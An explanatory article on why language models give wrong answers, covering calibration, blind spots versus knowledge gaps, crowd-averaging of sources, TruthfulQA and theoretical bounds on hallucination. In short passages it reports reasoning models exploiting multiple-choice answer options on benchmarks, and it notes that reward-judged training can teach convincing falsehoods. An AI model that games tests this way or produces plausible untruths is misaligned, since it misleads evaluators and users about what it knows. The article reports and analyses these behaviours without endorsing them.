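# How language models fail on questions outside the consensus of their training text, and how to tell a blind spot from a knowledge gap

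## What a language model learns from text, and the ways its answers go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers make one by running a learning procedure over an enormous collection of documents, the training text, until the program can predict how such documents continue. It can answer questions because text often contains a question followed by an answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on large language models.

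The method works well where the people who wrote the documents were mostly right, or where their mistakes differed enough to cancel out. It works badly when a fact appears in very few documents, when a false answer or the answer to a slightly different question appears in a great many, or when no document contains the answer. The resulting errors look much the same to a reader because the prose is always fluent, but they need different remedies. A user can fix a missing date by supplying it, while an error that familiar text keeps producing tends to come back.

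### Next-token prediction

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Next-token prediction means training the model to assign high probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Partway through training, a model given the opening "The capital of Australia is" might assign these made-up probabilities to the next token: "Canberra" 0.70, "Sydney" 0.20, "Melbourne" 0.06 and "a" 0.04. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the document. If that token is "Canberra", the penalty is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If it is "Sydney", the penalty is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to the next token.

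Over many documents, the average penalty is lowest for a model whose probabilities match the proportions in the text. Suppose seven in ten documents with this opening continue with "Canberra" and two in ten with "Sydney". The best predictions are then 0.70 and 0.20, and by the standard of the training the 0.20 on a wrong city is not a mistake, because the calculation uses only the proportions in the text and no facts about Australia. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to the risks of generative AI from the US standards agency, likewise says that these systems approximate the statistical distribution of their training data and that their output can be accurate or inaccurate. A real model does not keep a tally for each phrase, however. It generalises from similar sentences, which is why it can respond to questions that nobody has asked before.

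The consensus answer to a question is the answer that the training text gives most often to that question or to ones that look like it. It may differ from what experts believe. If a myth appears on thousands of popular pages and its refutation appears in a few specialist articles, the myth is the consensus answer, even if every specialist rejects it.

To produce an answer, the software picks one token from the model's distribution, adds it to the text, computes a new distribution and picks again. The temperature setting controls how strongly this choice favours the most probable token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the Australian example unchanged. At 0.5, "Canberra" rises to about 0.92 and "Sydney" falls to 0.07; at 2, they are 0.48 and 0.26. At zero, the software always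 takes the most probable token. The setting never changes which token is most probable, so if a model's leading answer is wrong, a low temperature only makes the model give that answer more consistently. Ten identical answers at temperature zero are also weak evidence of anything, because the setting produces the agreement.

### Post-training, calibration and abstention

Next-token prediction produces a base model. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate sample responses. Preference optimisation follows, which trains it to favour responses that human or automatic judges preferred. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. These methods can move a model away from a false consensus answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai,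 Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that several of them make models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions less often. However, these methods also worsen calibration.

Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the answers are right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of a weather forecast, in which it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A language model can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped those that meant the same, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models were well calibrated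 when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

Nobody trains base models to be calibrated, but their ordinary training may explain why they are. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Shifting a little probability away from its leading answers would lower the training penalty, so training should already have made this simple improvement. The argument requires that the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to reach a given answer, which is hard when it reasons at length first. Nakkiran and colleagues prove one step of this argument, offer weaker results for the others, and support the whole with experiments. Calibration is a property of a set of questions, not of a single answer.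 A model can therefore be well calibrated on a large trivia set and still be confidently wrong about every popular myth in it, provided that it is right slightly more often than its confidence implies on the other questions.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured how post-training affects a model's most confident errors. They asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions, and counted the wrong answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. Each base model made between 38 and 104 such errors. Each post-trained version made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many as its base model. In the pair built on Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 2 percentage points to 26. All ten models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training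 adjusts), so the multiples may not carry over to the largest current systems. However, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) lists several earlier studies that found the same loss of calibration. The conversation format seems to cause part of this loss. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

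Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". A model that lacks a fact should abstain, but most benchmarks score abstention as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which is one reason models guess.

### Knowledge gaps and blind spots

In a knowledge gap, the model lacks a particular fact, so it guesses or abstains, and supplying the fact corrects the answer. A simple example is a birthday that no document lists. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The model had learned what a birthday looks like but had no grounds for preferring one date to another, so its answer changed with each attempt. Guesses can also vary between models. In November 2025, the group asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One gave a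 statistical term, another an investment fund and the third a form of group purchase, and all three were wrong.

In a blind spot, familiar text leads the model to a wrong answer, so it repeats the same confident error. The standard illustration is the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people reply "two", although in the Bible Noah took the animals. The psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described the effect in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that Erickson and Mattson's participants accepted the false premise in 52.3% of cases across four such questions, despite knowing the facts. When the experimenters replaced Noah with Nixon, the effect vanished. One explanation is partial matching, in which people compare only some of a question's words with what they remember, and an ark, some animals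 and a biblical patriarch match well enough.

Inattention does not fully explain the effect. Speckmann and Unkelbach warned 98 students that some questions would be unanswerable and offered "can't say" as an option with each question. The students still gave the tempting answer to nearly half of the distorted questions. In later experiments, paying for correct answers reduced the effect only slightly.

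Language models have made the same error. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that early or smaller models often answered "two" to the Moses question. Because the question is famous, a model might also have read the solution, so *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) used 50 new questions of the same kind, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. A late version of GPT-3, the model family that preceded ChatGPT, accepted the false premise in 72% of them. The researchers found that the model had the fact needed to spot the mistake in every case, so ignorance cannot explain these errors. They suggest that people rarely reply to a question by disputing it, so the training text contains few examples of such replies and many plain answers. When they added an instruction to check the question for untrue assumptions,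 the share of accepted premises fell to 32%. Without that instruction, ChatGPT accepted 16% and GPT-4 accepted 8%, so the Moses question illustrates a blind spot clearly but is a poor test for a current model.

A model can have a blind spot even if it never learned the right answer. GPT-3 had learned the facts about the whales. A model whose training text repeats a myth often and corrects it rarely or never has less correct information to draw on, but it gives the same kind of confident wrong answer, reinforced by familiar text.

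Repetition alone does not prove a blind spot either. Huang and colleagues took the questions their post-trained models had answered wrongly with near certainty, and asked each one ten more times at a temperature of 0.7. In 68.4% of cases, the model gave the same false answer every time. Many of these questions were about people and things whose Wikipedia pages get modest traffic, so a missing or half-learned fact is a likelier cause than a popular myth. Post-training can apparently make a guess look like a firm belief. The scattered birthdays are a pure example of a knowledge gap, and gaps in practice may be harder to recognise.

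Some questions have answers that no text states, so a model has to work them out. It may fail at these in either way. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one. Over ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, and other models gave answers as high as seven, which resembles guessing. A model can instead respond to a new puzzle with the answer to an old one. Hagendorff and Fabi told GPT-3 that two cleaners clean two rooms in two hours and asked how long five cleaners need for five rooms. The correct answer is two hours, but GPT-3 answered five, which completes the pattern of equal numbers. Supplying a fact would not have helped in either case, because the models already had all the information they needed.

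### A field without an agreed vocabulary

Most people call all of these errors hallucinations. Many researchers find the word too broad, and some prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for the false memories that some patients produce to fill gaps in their memory. Researchers who use the term define it in conflicting ways. NIST applies it to any false content that a system presents with confidence. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) restricts it to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. Its example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model answers correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. The paper explicitly excludes errors that a model repeats because it learned a common misconception.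 *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term in the same narrow sense.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) nearly reverse that definition. They define a confabulation as a confident error that persists under every equivalent wording, instruction and sampling setting they try. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", which they illustrate with the Moses question. Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both papers. The table applies the three definitions to the same errors.

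| Error | Any confident falsehood | Wrong and changing from run to run | Wrong under every rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different wrong birthday each time, with no wording that brings out the date | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same popular myth, however the user words the question | Confabulation | No | Confabulation |
| A drug's target, right on some runs and wrong on others | Confabulation, when wrong | Confabulation | No |
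| "Two" to the Moses question on every run, but "it was Noah" under another wording | Confabulation | No | No |

Kim and colleagues use "blind spot" differently, to mean errors that detection methods miss. Their usage describes a limit of those methods rather than a model's tendency to follow familiar text.

Researchers define "hallucination" differently, so published error rates don't all measure the same thing. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on text models that had "hallucination" in their titles, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error regardless of the confidence the model expressed, 21% as output unfaithful to a source document, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. Only 23% distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty. A method can therefore score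 well at detecting hallucinations largely by flagging answers in which the model already admits doubt, while missing confident errors.

The group also surveyed 24 first authors on such papers. All but one said that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so. Nineteen said that one of the most important distinctions is whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies knowledge it has, but the papers seldom tested for this. Kim and colleagues looked further into 31 of the 91 papers. Nearly half of the 31 concluded that the model needed outside knowledge, and most of those had never checked whether rephrasing the question would remove the error.

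## How a model averages its sources, and when the average is wrong

A model trained on next-token prediction reproduces the proportions of its training text, so each answer draws on many writers at once. A group's combined answer can be better than almost any member's. Researchers have used this effect, known as the wisdom of crowds, to explain how a model can outperform the people it imitates. The effect depends on how the group's errors are distributed, which also helps predict which questions a model will get wrong.

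### Galton's ox and Condorcet's jury

In 1907 Francis Galton published an analysis of a competition at a Plymouth livestock show to guess how much a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. He discarded 13 defective entry cards and ranked the other 787 guesses. He took the middle guess as the crowd's verdict, since a majority would reject any other figure as too low or too high. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and corrected some errors. The middle guess was 1,208 pounds, not 1,207 as Galton had printed, and the true weight was 1,197, not 1,198. The mean of all the guesses equalled the true weight. Only one competitor had guessed 1,197, and about half of the guesses were below 1,162 or above 1,236.

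The mean did so well because guesses that were too high offset guesses that were too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* describes a survey in which nearly 7,000 readers estimated a distance of 2,486 km. A single reader was typically wrong by 918 km, a pair by 714 km and a group of 100 by 243 km. But adding people does not remove an error that they all share. If the most common map projection made the distance look 100 km too long, the average guess of even an infinitely large crowd of map readers would be 100 km too high.

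In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out the theory for a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. His jury theorem assumes that each member is right with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that the members are right or wrong independently. For an odd number n of members, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) over every j greater than n/2, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. This probability rises with n and approaches 1. If p is 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, about 75% in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101. If p is 0.4, larger groups do worse, and the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

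Members of a group are independent if learning whether one is right gives you no information about whether another is. A secret ballot does not guarantee this, because votes become correlated whenever they have common causes, such as the same evidence, language or methods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Jurors who never speak to each other will still make the same mistake if the same lying witness convinces them all.

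A later version of the theorem allows for shared circumstances that influence all the members' votes. It assumes that the members vote independently once those circumstances are fixed, and that the circumstances help more often than they mislead. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy no longer approaches certainty. It approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. If the shared evidence misleads people on one case in ten and helps them on the rest, even an enormous jury will be wrong on one case in ten. Similarly, adding more documents of the same kind to the training text makes the leading answer more stable, even when that answer is an error the documents share.

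Most questions have more than two possible answers, and in 2001 Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to cover them. In their version the group adopts the most popular answer, even if it has less than half the votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each member needs only to be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. A large group of independent members who are each right 40% of the time can be almost infallible if they choose each wrong answer less than 40% of the time.

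### A model as the mean of its sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, applied this reasoning to models that learn by imitation. Suppose that k sources wrote the training text and that each contributed equally to every question. Source i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y | x). A model that learned the text perfectly would give each answer the mean of those probabilities:

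f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × [f_1(y | x) + f_2(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)]

If one source names Canberra as Australia's capital with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, the model names it with probability 0.7.

This formula averages probabilities, whereas Galton averaged the guesses themselves. At temperature 1, a model that had learned only how often each guess appeared on Galton's cards would in effect draw a card at random rather than output the mean guess. It would give the true weight about once in 787 attempts.

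Sampling from the model without changing its probabilities therefore cannot beat the best source on average. Under any scoring rule, the model's expected score is the mean of the sources' expected scores, and a mean is never larger than the largest number in it. If three sources are right 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time.

A lower temperature changes this. At temperature zero, the model always gives the answer with the highest average probability across its sources, which amounts to a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues proved that the model outperforms the best source at sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always giving this answer does.

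When a model samples at a low temperature, the right answer's probability depends on how the wrong answers are split. Suppose that 100 sources each give one answer to a question, 40 of them are right, and the model's probabilities match these shares. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and then rescales them. If the other 60 sources spread evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer gets 0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²), or 73%. If they split evenly between two wrong answers, it gets 0.4² / (0.4² + 2 × 0.3²), or 47%. If they all agree, it gets 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²), or 31%.

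| Temperature | Right answer's share if the 60 spread over six wrong answers | If they split into two camps of 30 | If all 60 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 47% | 31% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In every column, a minority of 40 sources gives the correct answer. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor the most common answer, so it becomes reliably correct if the other sources' errors are scattered. If those errors agree, the most common answer is wrong, and a model that was right two times in five is never right.

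The example treats each answer as a single token. When answers are longer, different wrong answers that start with the same word can together outweigh the right one. Suppose the six scattered answers are the names of six saints, each starting with "Saint", and the right answer starts with another word. "Saint" then has 60% of the probability, so the model picks it at temperature zero and can no longer give the right answer, even though that is the most probable complete answer.

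### The chess test

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where ratings measure skill. They took games from Lichess, an online chess site, and kept only those by players below a chosen rating. They then trained models with 50 million parameters on these games to predict the next character in a game's written record. The models never received the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

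At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 each reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve on its sources.

The researchers then analyzed 100 games by the first of these models to find the source of the gain. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they make a serious mistake at a critical moment. If different players make different mistakes, no single bad move gets many votes.

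Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model gained nothing because a player rated 1500 does not resemble a 2000 who makes random mistakes, whereas a player rated 1000 does resemble a 1500 who makes them. To support this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred at least 100 times, and found the most variety in the data capped at 1000 and the least in the data capped at 1500. This is a correlation across three datasets, and it covers mainly openings and endgames because most middle-game positions occur only once. Still, it is what we would expect if the voting account is right, since a vote removes less error when players' mistakes are similar. The researchers also caution that their result concerns removing mistakes and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

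### Independent mistakes and specialist writers

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can do better than the people it imitates. The model can cancel its sources' independent errors, as voting does. It can also favour the sources that know the subject, or combine facts that no single source had all of, which a later section covers.

To study these separately, the group generated an artificial world. They kept the structure of a real database, in which facts link entities such as people, countries and occupations, but replaced the names with fictional ones. Simulated writers then produced short paragraphs about this world. A writer who did not know a fact stated a false one of the same type, for example by naming the wrong country. The group trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs. Because the names were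 invented, GPT-2 could not have learned the facts elsewhere.

In the test of independent errors, every writer knew a random selection of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest. With 100 writers who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single writer. Much as in the first column of the table, about 20 writers give the right answer to a typical question and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common.

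Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, in which case voting fails. A model can still succeed if the better-informed sources write more about the subject. The group expressed this by replacing the equal weights in the mixture formula with weights that depend on the question:

f̄(y | x) = g(1 | x) × f_1(y | x) + … + g(k | x) × f_k(y | x)

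Here g(i | x) is the probability that a text containing x comes from source i. In the earlier case, 60 sources agree on a wrong answer and 40 are right. If each of the 60 writes one document about the subject and each of the 40 writes three, the right answer has 120 documents against 60. Its share rises from 40% to 67% without any source changing its answer, and the model gives the right answer at temperature zero.

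The group proved that a model can beat both of two sources, a and b, in this way only if the source that is better on a question also tends to write more about it. Formally, if r_a and r_b are the sources' scores on a question, the average of (r_a − r_b) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) over the test questions must be greater than zero.

The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each writer expertise in some of them. Each writer knew 10% of all the facts in one version of the test and 1% in the other. The researchers varied how closely the writers kept to their expertise. At the strictest setting, a writer stated a fact with a probability equal to their accuracy on its topic, so they never wrote about topics on which they were always wrong. At the loosest, they stated a fifth of the facts even on those topics. With enough writers, the model came close to perfect accuracy in both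 versions, and it did better the more closely the writers kept to their expertise.

The result depends on people writing about what they know, which is more plausible for some subjects than for others. Most text about contract law probably comes from people with some legal training. But cardiologists have little reason to write that coughing cannot stop a heart attack. People who believe it can may pass the advice on, so the weights may favour the error on a question like this.

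### What happens when the errors agree

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, isolated the effect of agreement. The training text presented each of 5,000 mathematical problems twice, once with a correct derivation and once with a wrong one. The mistakes were random in one version of the text, while in the other every wrong derivation of a given type followed the same false rule. Krestnikov trained models of four sizes, from 3.5 to 86 million parameters, and measured how much probability each gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the proportions in the text would score 50%.

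At 86 million parameters, the correct solution held 59.0% of the probability against random errors. Against the consistent false rule, it held between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to length, because the false solutions were a little shorter on average and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct one held 46.7% to 49.3%, which is close to an even split.

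The mixture formula predicts 50% in both versions. The models roughly matched this prediction when the errors agreed and did somewhat better when the errors were random, though in this text only the largest of the four models showed that advantage. Small models put a lot of probability on solutions they had never seen, which lowers their scores and could hide a weak preference. A second set of mathematical text gave a similar figure, 59.4%, at 86 million parameters.

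The difference was larger when the models wrote their own solutions at temperature zero. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, against 35.5% for those trained with the false rule. A vote would produce the same pattern, because random errors split the wrong votes among different answers, while a shared false rule keeps them together. Increasing the false rule's share of the training solutions was like adding voters for it. The models preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed it, and in 90% when 80% did.

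Krestnikov originally offered a different explanation, based on compression. A model that predicts text well has in effect found a short description of it. Correct mathematics follows a few compact rules, whereas the model must memorise random errors one by one, so training might favour the truth because it takes less space to store. The main evidence was that the models preferred the correct solution to the false one in 47% of pairs when there was one false rule, but in 79% when there were two.

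Krestnikov has since withdrawn this evidence. With two possible errors, the probability of being wrong splits between them, so each loses more easily to the correct solution in a direct comparison. The total probability given to errors had barely changed, since the correct solution's share was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two. In another test, Krestnikov made the false rule longer by giving it more constants to store, but the models did not reject the longer rules more strongly. The idea of compression motivated the work, but the experiments do not establish it as the cause.

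A later control used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and varied whether the errors followed a pattern the models could learn. When the errors in the training text were chosen at random, the correct solution received 54.5% to 56.8% of the probability, measured against a set of about 17 possible errors. When the size of the error depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, the correct solution's share against the same set fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. The correct solution was still more probable than the specific error the pattern produced. In a model with 474 million parameters, it had 65% of their combined probability. Its overall share was low because probability was spread across the other errors. Krestnikov could not determine whether the models had moved towards the false system or had only become less sure of the correct one.

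Not every consistent error survived in the experiments. One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation, lost to the correct solution, which held 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Nobody has explained why. The models were tiny by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. Commercial models do share some errors, though. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, found 172 yes-or-no questions about writing systems that models from four companies all answered wrongly, and attributes the pattern to shared training text.

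### Popular misconceptions and TruthfulQA

Popular myths are an everyday example of errors that many sources share. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to test models on 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. Examples include what happens if you smash a mirror and whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The researchers call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely under the distribution of the training text. They contrast this with an ordinary failure to learn, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1,241 × 123, which is really 152,643. A larger model should do better at multiplication because it learns more from its text, but the same improvement could make it more likely to repeat a myth.

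The 2021 results matched that prediction. The best system, the largest GPT-3 with an instruction that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, and the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth of its size. Part of the small models' advantage came from giving uninformative answers, since even "no comment" counted as truthful. The smallest GPT-3 answered the mirror question by saying that mirrors reflect light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Only 21% of the best system's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

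Lin and colleagues had tested draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, so the remaining questions might have exposed some quirk of GPT-3 unrelated to imitation. Three checks make this less likely. The GPT-Neo/J models, which played no part in choosing the questions, also became less truthful with size. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores, as one would expect if the wrong answers came from a blind spot due to familiar text.

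These results are now out of date. In January 2025, the benchmark's creators released a revised version, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, and judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to the human baseline on it. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists May 2026 scores of 81.88 for Qwen3-235B and 79.68 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA (Score)* (2026). Such figures are hard to compare with the original 58% because that figure came from people judging full written answers, while many later evaluations let the model choose from a list.

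The answer options in a multiple-choice test can reveal which one is correct. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules, could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. Several wrong options may paraphrase one another, and *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that a model can then do much better than chance by choosing the odd one out. The revised version therefore pairs one correct answer with one wrong answer of similar length and format.

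Some clues remain in the revised version. *Judging by the cover* reports that a basic statistical model can separate its true answers from its false ones without seeing the question, using six surface features that include negations, hedging and the number of words. Newer models may be better at using such clues. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026) compared 27 models on 15 question-answering benchmarks, with and without showing them the answer options, and found that current reasoning models are especially good at exploiting the options.

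The questions have also been public since 2021, so a new model may have been trained on them and their answers. A high score today shows that a model can handle well-known myths, at least when the correct answer is among the options. It is weak evidence of how the model handles shared errors that no benchmark covers.

### How context and post-training change the vote

Comparing a language model to a crowd that votes once on each question leaves out several things, including that writers copy from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model of voting in which each member repeats an opinion leader's judgment with some probability, which makes the group less independent than its size suggests. Training counts texts even when they aren't independent, so if a hundred websites reword one mistaken article, the error can gain a hundred votes.

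The weights also change with the wording of a prompt, because a model predicts what would follow that particular text. An opening in the style of a medical journal makes the continuation more like what doctors write, and one in the style of a conspiracy forum makes it less so. The same weighting can favour an answer that is usually right but wrong for the person asking. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, asked GPT-3 for the nearest supermarket while they were in Oxford, and it placed one at the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. That answer may be true for some Americans, but it was wrong for the researchers.

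A different prompt does not necessarily bring out better knowledge. In the TruthfulQA experiments, Lin and colleagues found that an instruction encouraging truthfulness made GPT-3 truthful more often but did not significantly change the share of answers that were both true and informative.

Post-training can completely override the average of a model's sources. Evans and colleagues argued in 2021 that reinforcement learning from human feedback frees a model from imitating its sources, because it rewards answers according to how people judge them. What the model learns then depends on the judges. Judges who check facts carefully and consistently penalise falsehoods can make a correct answer the model's usual one, even if only a minority of sources gave it. But if judges reward whatever sounds right, the model may learn to produce convincing falsehoods, and training won't correct a misconception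 that the judges share with the training text.

An assistant's probabilities also partly reflect what the judges rewarded, so a user cannot take 95% to mean that 95% of sources agree.

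## Missing facts: why a model guesses instead of saying it does not know

A model would make mistakes even if every document in its training text were true, because no collection of documents contains every fact. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One described a thesis from Carnegie Mellon in 2002, another a thesis from Harvard in 2005 and the third a thesis from MIT in 2007. All three titles sounded plausible for a computer science thesis, but none was correct.

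The group's 2026 paper in *Nature* traces such guesses to two causes. Next-token prediction pushes a model towards plausible falsehoods about facts that rarely appear in its training text. Post-training could remove these falsehoods, but developers compare their models on tests that reward guessing.

### From judging statements to writing them

The mathematical argument rests on the idea that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Kalai and colleagues use a text generator as a classifier to sort statements into valid and invalid, and show that the classifier's mistakes set a minimum for the generator's error rate.

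Suppose a finite set of plausible texts is divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The set excludes gibberish, and "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text contains only valid texts. The generator's error rate, err, is the probability that it produces an error.

The classifier faces a test in which half the items are valid texts, in the same proportions as in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. It looks up the probability that the generator gives to each item. If this is above 1/E, it labels the item valid, and otherwise it labels it an error. Let m be the share of items that it labels wrongly. The theorem is:

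err ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

The term V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the generator's output above the 1/E threshold and the share of the training text above it.

The factor of two comes from adding up the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Each error it accepts makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the generator produces that error with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. If the valid texts it rejects make up a share r of the training text, they make up r/2 of the test. A calibrated generator must put about r of its own output below the threshold. At most V/E of that output can be valid, since there are V valid texts and each has a probability of 1/E or less, so the rest must be errors.

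A version of the theorem for questions replaces V/E with the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question. Suppose some people's birthdays appear in no document, but text about these people would always give a date. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The generator has no information that favours the right date, so the classifier can do no better than chance and m is 1/2. If δ is zero, the error rate is at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. A model that picks one of the 365 dates at random is wrong 99.7% of the time, which is close to this bound.

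The theorem also covers errors unrelated to missing facts. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a model makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of", although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that the model must be wrong at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common. More training text would not help. By contrast, modern models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn.

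### Facts that appear once

Birthdays follow no such pattern. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of pets. With enough labelled examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

For facts of this kind, the group proved a more specific result. It assumes that each question's answer was chosen at random, independently of the others. Let N be the number of training examples and s the singleton rate, which is the share of examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the training text. With a probability of at least 99%:

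err ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If s is 20%, a calibrated model trained only on next-token prediction should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This approximation is accurate only when there is a lot of training text. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, leaving a minimum of 18%. With one million, they subtract more than 12 points, leaving a minimum below 8%.

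Facts the model has seen only once help predict its errors because they indicate how many facts it has never seen. Alan Turing devised this method of estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably do not appear at all, and the guaranteed errors fall on those.

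The proof by Kalai and colleagues relies on the training data containing no information about the missing answers. Those answers could just as well be chosen at random after training, so no learning procedure can favour them. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated program that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses the rest. Its error rate is almost exactly s, so the minimum error rate cannot be raised much.

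Country capitals appear in so many documents that their singleton rate is practically zero. The formula then gives no minimum error rate, which is consistent with models rarely getting capitals wrong. Models are also unlikely to get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents mention it, while a private person's birthday may appear only in a single obituary. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between errors, singleton rate and calibration.

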